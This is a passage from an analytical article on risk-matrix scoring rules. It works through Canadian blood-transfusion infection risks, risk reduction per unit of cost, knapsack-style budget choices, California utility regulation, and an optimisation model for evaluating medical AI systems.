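| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 (joint 5th) | 10,000 (joint 1st) | joint 1st | joint 4th |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 (joint 5th) | 10,000 (joint 1st) | joint 1st | joint 4th |
| Hepatitis G | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 (joint 5th) | 1 (11th) | 9th | 7th |
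| Syphilis | 0.000006 | 10,000 | 0.06 (8th) | 600 (5th) | 6th | 8th |
| Hepatitis B | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 (9th) | 10 (8th) | 10th | 10th |
| HTLV | 0.0000008 | 10,000 | 0.008 (10th) | 80 (6th) | 7th | 9th |
| Hepatitis C | 0.000004 | 1,000 | 0.004 (11th) | 4 (9th) | 11th | 11th |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.000026 | 100 | 0.0026 (12th) | 0.26 (12th) | 12th | 12th |

Epstein-Barr virus causes glandular fever, and cytomegalovirus usually causes no symptoms in healthy people. HTLV is a rare cause of leukaemia. Doctors have not linked hepatitis G, TT virus or SEN virus to any hepatitis, yet hepatitis G ties with HIV under the product. The severity scale has no zero, and a virus with no known illness still gets a 10.

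The twelve infections form 66 pairs. In 17 of them, one infection is at least as frequent and at least as severe as the other, so every rule agrees on the order. One other pair, HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (a fatal brain disease), has identical values for frequency and severity. The order of the remaining 48 pairs depends on how the rule weighs frequency against severity, and the product and the quadratic form rank 19 of them in opposite orders.

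### What the frequencies count

The frequency column measures different events for different infections. The HIV figure estimates the chance that an infectious donation gets past screening. The Epstein-Barr figure is the share of donors who have antibodies, meaning they caught the virus at some point. Most of their donations harm nobody, partly because most adult patients have had the virus too. Since 1999, Canadian blood services have also filtered white cells out of donated blood, which makes Epstein-Barr and cytomegalovirus less likely to reach the patient.

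Whether Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus rank above HIV under the product therefore depends on the share of antibody-positive donations that make someone ill, which the table does not give. If that share is one in 900 for Epstein-Barr, the virus ties with HIV at 0.1, and if it is lower, HIV ranks higher. For cytomegalovirus, the tie comes at one in 400.

The team found no data on Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in donors, so they used the rate in the whole population, which they acknowledge probably overstates the risk. The disease's joint first place under the quadratic form depends on that substitute figure.

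### How firmly HIV leads

HIV and Epstein-Barr are the most interesting pair, because the product ranks Epstein-Barr 900 times higher and the quadratic form ranks HIV slightly higher. The break-even formula puts the tie at an exponent of log 900,000 / log 1,000, or about 1.98. HIV climbs gradually as the exponent rises:

| Severity exponent | HIV's place (joint with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease) | Infections still ahead |
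|---|---|---|
| just above 1 to 1.08 | 5th | Epstein-Barr, cytomegalovirus, TT virus, SEN virus |
| 1.08 to 1.37 | 4th | Epstein-Barr, cytomegalovirus, TT virus |
| 1.37 to 1.87 | 3rd | Epstein-Barr, cytomegalovirus |
| 1.87 to 1.98 | 2nd | Epstein-Barr |
| above 1.98 | 1st | none |

An exponent of 2 is only just past the last threshold. Cutting HIV's severity by 6%, from 100,000 to 94,000, lowers its quadratic score to 8,836, behind Epstein-Barr's 9,000. Nobody who picks a severity from five categories can be accurate to 6%. Rounding also makes HIV's lead much smaller. Its frequency of 0.000001 is rounded from an estimate of one in 752,000 donations, and the unrounded figure gives a score of about 13,300.

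Wider steps on the severity scale would have the same effect as a higher exponent. HIV is three categories above Epstein-Barr, so it would rank first under the plain product if each category were at least 97 times as bad as the one below. A panel therefore has to decide whether a death is a thousand times as bad as a few extra days in hospital or nearly a million times as bad.

Under the average, HIV ranks first if the divisor is below about 111,000 and joint fourth if it is above about 333,000. A team could therefore move HIV down three places by leaving room on its severity scale for a possible worse harm in the future, without changing its view of HIV.

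### The same list with newer figures

Blood has become much safer since the 1990s. O'Brien (2025) estimates the current risks from 2022 to 2024 data in *Surveillance Report*, the annual review by Canadian Blood Services.

| Infection | Frequency in the study | Newer estimate | Product, old and new | Quadratic form, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 13.2 million | 0.1 → 0.0076 | 10,000 → 758 |
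| Hepatitis B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.1 million | 0.01 → 0.00024 | 10 → 0.24 |
| Hepatitis C | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 72.1 million | 0.004 → 0.000014 | 4 → 0.014 |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 16 million | 0.1 → below 0.0063 | 10,000 → below 625 |

The new figure for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease covers only the variant that people catch from infected beef. It is based on the assumption that blood services accept donors who lived in affected countries, which Canada has done without exception since November 2023. O'Brien counts five cases worldwide caught through transfusion, none in Canada.

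With these figures, and the others unchanged, HIV drops to third under the quadratic form, behind Epstein-Barr and cytomegalovirus. It would now need an exponent of about 2.36 to rank first. Under the average with a divisor of 100,000, HIV stays first, because its score falls only from 0.5000005 to 0.50000004.

### Ranks instead of numbers

Most registers hold only categories, so it is worth seeing how much of the order survives when ranks replace the numbers. The study has five severity categories and six frequency categories, from "extremely low" (below one in 100,000) to "very high" (above one in ten). Numbering them 1 to 5 and 1 to 6 gives:

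| Infections | True products | Ranks added | Ranks multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr, cytomegalovirus | 90, 40 | 8 | 12 |
| TT virus | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| SEN virus, HIV, Creutzfeldt-Jakob, hepatitis G | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Syphilis, hepatitis B, HTLV | 0.06, 0.01, 0.008 | 5 | 4, 6, 4 |
| Hepatitis C, bacterial contamination | 0.004, 0.0026 | 4 | 3, 4 |

Among the twelve infections, adding the ranks creates ties but never puts a smaller product above a larger one, because both scales rise in tenfold steps. This agreement isn't quite guaranteed, because HTLV's frequency lies just below the lowest category and the products of two risks with the same sum can differ by a factor of nearly 100.

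Multiplying the ranks does worse. Hepatitis B and TT virus tie at 6, although their true products differ by a factor of 300. Hepatitis B also scores above SEN virus, whose true product is 20 times as large, and bacterial contamination scores above hepatitis C, although hepatitis C has the larger true product.

Counting the severity rank twice also reproduces the order of the quadratic form. HIV gets 11 and Epstein-Barr gets 10, a one-step gap that suggests a tenfold difference, but the real difference is 11%. Someone who saw only the ranks would have no reason to suspect that HIV's lead was so small.

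### What the study found

Vatanpour and colleagues checked that their data met Cox's condition. The rank correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, so the worse infections tended strongly to be rarer. They then put all twelve infections on a four-colour matrix.

The matrix made no outright error on the twelve real infections. It rated Epstein-Barr and cytomegalovirus medium and the other ten low, and both medium risks had larger products than any low one. But the low category included both HIV and TT virus, and its products varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The matrix defines low risks as needing only the current standard controls, so ten of the twelve infections got the same advice, which is a fairly serious failure for a tool meant to set priorities.

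The team had to generate data to look for the reversal that Cox predicted. They fitted a curve linking frequency to severity and noticed that no real infection had a frequency between about 0.00003 and 0.01. They chose two frequencies in this gap, took the upper and lower ends of the 95% prediction range for the risk at each, and rounded the severities to the nearest category, which produced four artificial hazards. The matrix rated two of them medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.50. It rated TT virus low, although that virus has an observed product of 3 and an estimated one of 10 on the fitted curve. The matrix thus ranked both artificial hazards above a risk at least six times as large.

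The evidence is thin because it rests on two invented points at the optimistic or pessimistic edge of a curve fitted to twelve infections. The abstract describes the practical scope of the problem as limited. Still, a hazard with those numbers could easily exist, and the error comes from the colours of three cells, so it doesn't depend on the curve.

The severity and frequency ranks explain how those cells got into the wrong order. They are 3 and 3 for one artificial hazard, 2 and 4 for the other, and 1 and 6 for TT virus. Multiplying the ranks gives 9, 8 and 6, which matches the colours. Adding them gives 6, 6 and 7, which correctly puts TT virus first. Colouring this grid by the sum of the ranks would therefore have avoided the reversal, and the negative correlation would have done no harm.

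The paper describes a similar remedy from Alberta, where the drinking-water authorities assign numerical scores to frequency and consequence and use their product to place each risk on the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids results worse than random, as long as the scores are valid. They don't recommend abandoning matrices, and they offer no replacement for cases without data. They advise considering whether severe hazards are likely to be rarer, comparing the matrix with a fitted risk function where data exist, and treating the result as only one input to a decision.

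### The infection that every rule ranked last

Bacterial contamination ranks twelfth under the product, the quadratic form and both averages. It is the only entry with the same rank in every column of the first table, so an analyst who tested only the choice of rule would call this the most reliable result on the list.

Hospital reports suggest otherwise. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Transfusion Transmitted Injuries Surveillance System (TTISS) 2020-2024 Summary Report* (2026), participating hospitals reported 42 bacterial infections from blood components in those five years, about 8 per million units. Three patients had major or long-term effects, and one death was possibly related. The report gives only bacterial infections their own category, so viral infections might be counted under "other". Infections that develop slowly might also not have been detected yet. But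 O'Brien also reports that no investigation Canadian Blood Services closed in 2024 traced an infection to a transfusion.

The most likely problem is the severity of 100. That value represents a minor illness, while a death scores 100,000 on the same scale. One death among 42 infections contributes about 2,400 to the average severity, 24 times the study's figure for the whole infection. If the register lists the fatal outcome separately, at one death in roughly 5.3 million units, its product is 0.019 and its quadratic score is about 1,900, both about two and a half times HIV's current scores.

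A single death is weak evidence for a rate. This one also happened in 2020, before Canadian Blood Services began treating platelets, the blood product in which bacteria multiply most easily, to inactivate any bacteria in them. But it does show that bacteria's place at the bottom of the ranking isn't secure. The rules all agreed because they used the same two numbers, so their agreement isn't evidence that the numbers are right.

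The list of infections also leaves out the causes of most transfusion-related deaths. Of the 37 deaths that the Public Health Agency of Canada classes as possibly or probably related to blood components, 32 followed fluid overload, acute lung injury or other breathing difficulties. No scoring rule could have ranked these complications at the top, because they weren't on the list.

### A procedure for any register

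The same checks work on any list of risks, and a spreadsheet is enough.

1. Write down the event that each likelihood counts, and convert entries that count a different one. In the blood data this step matters more than the choice of formula, since the top two places under the product depend on it.
2. Mark the pairs in which one risk is at least as likely and at least as severe as the other. No reasonable rule will reverse these, so any argument about them has to be about the inputs.
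3. Rank the list under the product and the quadratic form, and under the average with at least two divisors if anyone intends to use it. Note the highest and lowest place of each risk.
4. Move the uncertain inputs, one at a time, across the range that an informed person might defend. For a judgement, one category up or down is a fair minimum.
5. Compare the result with whatever harms somebody has counted, including harms that are not on the list.

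Step 4 gives the following for the blood data, with the study's original frequencies:

| Change to one input | Place under the product | Place under the quadratic form |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, severity one category lower | joint 5th → joint 8th | joint 1st → 5th |
| Epstein-Barr, severity one category lower | 1st → 2nd | 3rd → 5th |
| Epstein-Barr, severity one category higher | 1st → 1st | 3rd → 1st |
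| Bacterial contamination, severity one category higher | 12th → 9th | 12th → 8th |
| TT virus, frequency 0.02 instead of 0.3 | 3rd → joint 3rd | 7th → joint 9th |

Estimates of how many donors carry TT virus run from 2% to 60%. This thirtyfold uncertainty barely affects its rank under the product rule, because the next infection down scores far lower. HIV's rank is much less stable, even though its frequency is among the better known on the list.

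An analyst can report these results as ranges. HIV ranks anywhere from joint first to joint eighth, depending on the rule and on one judgement of severity. Cytomegalovirus stays in the top four through every change in the table, provided that carrying antibodies is the event of interest. These ranges are more useful to a manager than a single list numbered from 1 to 12, which would make both positions look equally certain.

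Risk registers without measured frequencies need one more test. Thakur, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk management in a blood center*, rated the probability of each risk event at a blood centre in Delhi from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), as many hospitals would. A team with ratings like these can renumber the levels in doubling steps (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), then in tenfold steps (1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000), and rank the risks again each time. It then has to decide which step size is right only for the risks whose rank changes.

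## Using scores to decide where to spend

A risk with a high score may be more expensive to reduce than one with a lower score. Suppose risk A has an expected loss of €100,000 a year and risk B one of €40,000. One measure would cut A to €95,000, another would cut B to €5,000, and each costs €20,000 a year. Spending the money on A because it has the higher score leaves a total expected loss of €135,000 a year, while spending it on B leaves €105,000.

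Measures should be compared by the drop in score they produce, divided by their cost. A's measure removes €0.25 of expected loss per euro spent, so it isn't worth buying. B's removes €1.75, and would have to cost seven times as much to be equally poor value.

This calculation only works if differences between scores are meaningful, and they rarely are when the scores are products of ranks. The choice of rule also matters, because a team that squares severity will favour measures that limit damage, such as fire doors, over measures that prevent the fire.

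### Ranking measures instead of risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency began ranking environmental risks in the 1980s to see whether its budget matched them. In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt argues that an agency that wants the most risk reduction for its money should rank the available actions rather than the risks. He plots how far each of three risks would fall as spending on it rises. The smallest risk has the steepest curve, so the next dollar should go to reducing it. The largest risk comes second and the middle one third.

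Hammitt also objects that splitting one risk into several entries changes the ranking, which is a problem with any risk register. Analysts can instead group actions by how much each achieves per dollar, which gives them a reason for the grouping.

Ranking actions takes more information than ranking risks, including what each action costs, how well it works and whether it makes some other risk worse. Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the ones that can be reduced most per dollar.

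*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) uses simulations to compare ways of choosing which risk-reduction measures to fund. The simulated conditions favoured simple formulas such as probability times impact, because the components were independent and the measures did not affect one another. Even so, choosing by the size of the risk achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same money. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except at the smallest budgets.

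Small budgets are difficult because nobody can buy half a flood wall. Suppose a firm has €100,000 and three possible measures:

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €60,000 | €90,000 | 1.50 |
| Q | €50,000 | €70,000 | 1.40 |
| R | €50,000 | €65,000 | 1.30 |

Starting from the top, the firm buys P and can't afford anything else. Q and R together would have removed €135,000 instead of €90,000. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) treats the choice of which dead satellites and rocket bodies to clear as a knapsack problem. It recommends hazard removed per dollar for a first screening and notes that the exact answer may differ.

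### California's utilities

California's energy regulator, the CPUC, makes large electricity and gas companies apply this reasoning to their safety spending. Each company ranks its risks by expected loss to decide which ones to analyse in detail. It then calculates a benefit-cost ratio for each group of similar assets, dividing the dollar value of the risk reduction by the cost of the measure. Wildfire work alone made up 27% of the revenue that Pacific Gas and Electric needed from its customers in 2024, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework*.

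Until a December 2022 decision, the companies scored each consequence as a share of a fixed range and then weighted it. The CPUC illustrates the change with an event that kills 20 people, causes 500 million customer-minutes of power cuts and costs $1 billion. Under the old method, the event scores 28.75 points, of which the deaths account for 10, or 35%. Under the new method, which values each death at $10 million, the event's consequences total $2.45 billion, and the deaths account for 8%.

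A measure that saves lives therefore gets a much smaller share of the credit than before, although the event is the same. The assumptions behind the new figure are at least visible, so anyone who finds $10 million per death too low can replace it. In the old score, the value placed on a death was hidden in the weights and in the decision to end the scale at 100 deaths.

### Why one list can't fit every budget

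Measures often guard against the same event, so the value of one depends on which others are in place. For example, suppose a museum store faces a flood from burst pipes and a fire. Each has an expected frequency of 0.1 a year and would cost €1 million, so the expected loss from each is €100,000 a year. Three measures are available, each costing €50,000 a year. A night guard would catch 60% of floods and 60% of fires in time, a shut-off valve would stop 90% of floods, and a gas extinguisher would stop 90% of fires. We assume that each measure works or fails independently of the others.

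| Measures bought | Expected loss left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | €80,000 | €120,000 |
| Valve, or extinguisher | €110,000 | €90,000 |
| Guard and valve, or guard and extinguisher | €44,000 | €156,000 |
| Valve and extinguisher | €20,000 | €180,000 |
| All three | €8,000 | €192,000 |

If the museum can afford only one measure, it should hire the guard, but if it can afford two, it should buy the valve and the extinguisher instead. No single priority list works for both budgets, because the list for the smaller one has to put the guard first. Updating the list after each purchase doesn't help. Once the museum has the guard, the valve saves only another €36,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so a museum that buys one measure at a time stops after hiring the guard.

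All three scoring rules have this problem. Both events have the same severity and the measures change only likelihood, so each measure lowers the score by the fall in likelihood times a constant: one half under the average, severity under the product, and severity squared under the quadratic form. All three rules therefore rank the guard first. Changing the exponent on severity would not help, because the problem comes from scoring each measure as if it were the only one.

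Morton, in *My Approach to Research*, quotes a 2006 paper by Brown and colleagues on defending infrastructure, which makes the same objection to priority lists. Working down a list means assuming that the best set of *n* + 1 actions is the best set of *n* plus one more, but the two sets "may have nothing in common". This is true of the museum, whose best pair of measures doesn't include its best single measure.

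*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) reports a similar result from a model built on a real emergency plan. The model covers 52 projects that the state of Iowa was considering against 16 hazards, from tornadoes to cyberattacks. It expresses all consequences in dollars and selects the projects that leave the smallest expected loss within a budget. At $600,000, the best set was projects 2, 20, 47 and 48. At $700,000, project 2 dropped out and projects 17 and 51 were added.

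In the model, the size of a risk is also a poor guide to where to spend the next dollar. The model attributes nearly nine tenths of Iowa's expected loss to human disease and less than 3% to floods. Yet project 20, which deals only with floods, is in the best set at every budget because it costs just $24,000. The first $5 million buys about 97% of the reduction that all 52 projects together could achieve.

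The dollar amounts are less reliable. Akbari and MacKenzie chose how to convert the state's letter grades into percentages, and in their conversion an A-grade project cuts the consequences it addresses by 20%. If project 20, which costs $24,000, did that for every consequence of a severe flood, it would save about $42 million a year, which is hard to believe. They tried three other conversions, and the changes were mostly among borderline projects. With a $20 million budget, though, one conversion replaced two expensive projects with ten cheaper ones.

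### Cox's argument about correlated effects

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues against priority lists in general. He compares choosing the set of measures with the greatest benefit, for instance the highest expected utility, with ranking the measures and buying from the top until the money runs out. Both are common advice, but they conflict when the effects of the measures are uncertain and correlated, and the ranked list then does not give the greatest benefit. He says this problem affects scoring systems for terrorism, pollution, software flaws and business risks.

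For example, a town can afford two of three flood alarms. Each alarm protects a different district, has a 50% chance of working, and would save ten lives if it worked. Alarms 1 and 2 use the same untested sensor, so either both work or both fail, while alarm 3 uses a different sensor. Alarms 1 and 2 together have a 50% chance of saving nobody, compared with 25% for alarms 1 and 3. The three alarms tie when scored separately, so if alarm 2 is slightly cheaper than alarm 3, ranking them by risk reduction per unit of cost selects alarms 1 and 2, even though they could fail together.

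Both pairs save ten lives on average, so a town that cares only about the average loses nothing by following the list. Correlation of this kind matters to a town that would give up something to avoid the worst outcome. Many people give severity extra weight for that reason, but scoring each measure separately hides the risk they want to avoid. Overlap, as in the museum, matters even to someone who looks only at averages.

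Cox recommends choosing the whole set at once, as investors do when they build a portfolio. The thesis *Prioritization via stochastic optimization* reports that practitioners in industry and government often still make ranked lists, although academics tend to dismiss these lists for ignoring such dependencies.

A ranked list is useful partly because budgets change. Morton describes a nuclear plant in Texas whose risk managers pick about 50 projects from 600 each year and rank them for the owners. The number of projects funded can change during the year, and everyone can see from the ranking which to drop. The ranking can also be chosen to allow for an uncertain budget. If the museum must commit to a list before it knows its budget, putting the guard first is better on average when the chance of affording only one measure is above 44%. Below that, it is better to put the valve and the extinguisher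 first.

To account for uncertain budgets, the CPUC requires each company to present four optimised portfolios, at 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its forecast spending, so the regulator can see which measures are added or dropped as the budget changes.

### When a list is good enough

Choosing measures in order of risk reduction per unit of cost comes close to selecting the best set if the measures act on different events, their successes don't depend on a shared weakness, and each one costs little compared with the budget. Cox's index reached 98% to 100% under roughly these conditions.

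A ranked list is also easier to question. *Asset-Normalized Distribution Reliability Budget Optimization Using Historical Outage Benefits and Work-Type Learning* (2026), on choosing repairs for power lines, offers both a ranking, which field engineers can easily review, and an exact solver, which serves as the benchmark once measures interact. Checking a short register takes no special software, because twenty measures form about a million possible sets and a computer can total the cost and remaining risk of each.

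### The optimisation model for hospital software

Brayé and colleagues, whose three formulas this comparison started from, also propose an optimisation model meant to replace the trial and error that expert panels use when they assess medical AI systems. The experts rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 6, where 1 means "ultra residual" and 6 "extremely severe". They also list ethical requirements, such as confidentiality or human oversight, and set a limit for each, which is lower for more demanding requirements. A table of weights records how closely each risk relates to each requirement.

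For every requirement, the weighted average of the risk scores must not exceed the limit. The solver then picks a likelihood and a severity for every risk so that the smallest score is as high as possible. This gives the loosest targets that still satisfy the limits, which is useful because reducing every risk as far as possible is often too expensive or not feasible.

Suppose a system has two risks, a data leak and a missed alarm, scored by the product rule. For confidentiality, the weighted average of the scores can be at most 12, with a weight of 8 on the leak and 2 on the alarm. For oversight, the limit is 20 and the weights are reversed. If both risks score 12, both averages are 12, which is within both limits. The lower score can't exceed 12, because a weighted average is never below the lower score, and the confidentiality average is limited to 12.

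The same reasoning works for any number of risks and any weights. The highest achievable minimum score is the highest score within the strictest limit, and giving every risk that score satisfies all the limits. This value depends only on the limits, so finding it does not require a solver.

The panel can't use the model alone to decide where to spend, either, because it includes neither the present score of each risk nor the cost of any measure. Its output is a set of targets. To choose what to fund, the panel would have to list the possible measures with their costs and look for the cheapest set that meets every limit.

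An average can also hide a severe risk. If ten equally weighted risks include nine that score 1 and one that scores 36, the average is 4.5, which is within a limit of 5. A developer could lower the average further by adding trivial risks to the register, which is another way to do the "risk hacking" that legal scholars fear under the AI Act.

### Limits that don't carry over

On ratings from 1 to 6, the highest possible score is 6 under the average, 36 under the product and 216 under the quadratic form. Brayé and colleagues use the same model for all three rules and print one sample set of data, which uses the average but has visible limits from 28 to 214. Since no average can exceed 6, even a system in which every risk has the worst possible ratings would stay within those limits.

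The strictest of the printed limits, 28, makes a very different demand under each rule:

| Rule | Highest possible score | Highest score within 28 | Likelihood and severity that give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Product | 36 | 25 | 5 and 5 |
| Quadratic form | 216 | 27 | 3 and 3 |

Rescaling the limit doesn't solve this. A limit of 28 out of 216 scales to 0.78 under the average, but the lowest possible average is 1, so no system could pass. A panel might decide that ratings of 3 and 3 are just acceptable, which gives limits of 3 for the average, 9 for the product and 27 for the quadratic form. The rules still disagree about other risks. A likelihood of 6 with a severity of 2 scores 24 under the quadratic form and passes, but it fails under the other two. A likelihood of 1 with a severity of 6 passes only under the product. A panel that changes its rule therefore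 has to set its limits again, preferably by judging a handful of specific risks.

Brayé and colleagues tested the model on 810 randomly generated instances, with up to 500 risks and 400 requirements. They ran three solvers on each and stopped any run after 300 seconds. The fastest, Chuffed, averaged less than a second with the mean or the product and about eight seconds with the quadratic form. The slowest often ran out of time on the quadratic form.

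The tests did not compare the ratings that each rule led to, so they do not show how the choice of rule changes which risks a hospital would reduce. For seven instances, no solver proved within the time limit that its answer was the best, though the best value follows immediately from the strictest limit.

### What a record should state

Other people can check a spending decision only if the record lets them repeat the calculation. For the museum's shut-off valve, it might look like this:

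| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | water from a burst pipe reaches the stored collection |
| Period | one year |
| Likelihood | 0.1 expected events, based on three floods in 30 years |
| Severity and unit | €1 million in restoration costs, averaged over past floods |
| Rule and exponent | likelihood × severity, exponent 1 |
| Score | €100,000 a year |
| Limit | act above €20,000 a year; valid for this rule and unit only |
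| Measure and effect | shut-off valve; likelihood falls to 0.01 |
| Cost | €50,000 a year, including installation spread over ten years and maintenance |
| Overlap | assumes no night guard; with one, likelihood falls from 0.04 to 0.004 |

A reader can calculate from these entries that the valve removes €1.80 of expected loss per euro spent, or €0.72 if the museum already has a guard. Someone who prefers an exponent of 2 can recalculate the score from the same line. A register that uses the average also has to list the amount it divides each loss by.

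The CPUC lets companies adjust their risk values to reflect aversion to large losses, but requires them to file the unadjusted values too. Its records must also include line-item costs, the amount of work and the timing.

Costs need to be defined as carefully as likelihoods. The CPUC's current rules don't specify how to treat operating and maintenance expenses in a benefit-cost ratio, so each company uses its own method and the ratios aren't comparable. According to Energy Central, the regulator opened a proceeding on 30 April 2026 with four aims, one of which is to update the method for calculating these ratios. Until there is a common method, a record has to show whether the cost covers only the purchase or also the upkeep, and over how many years.
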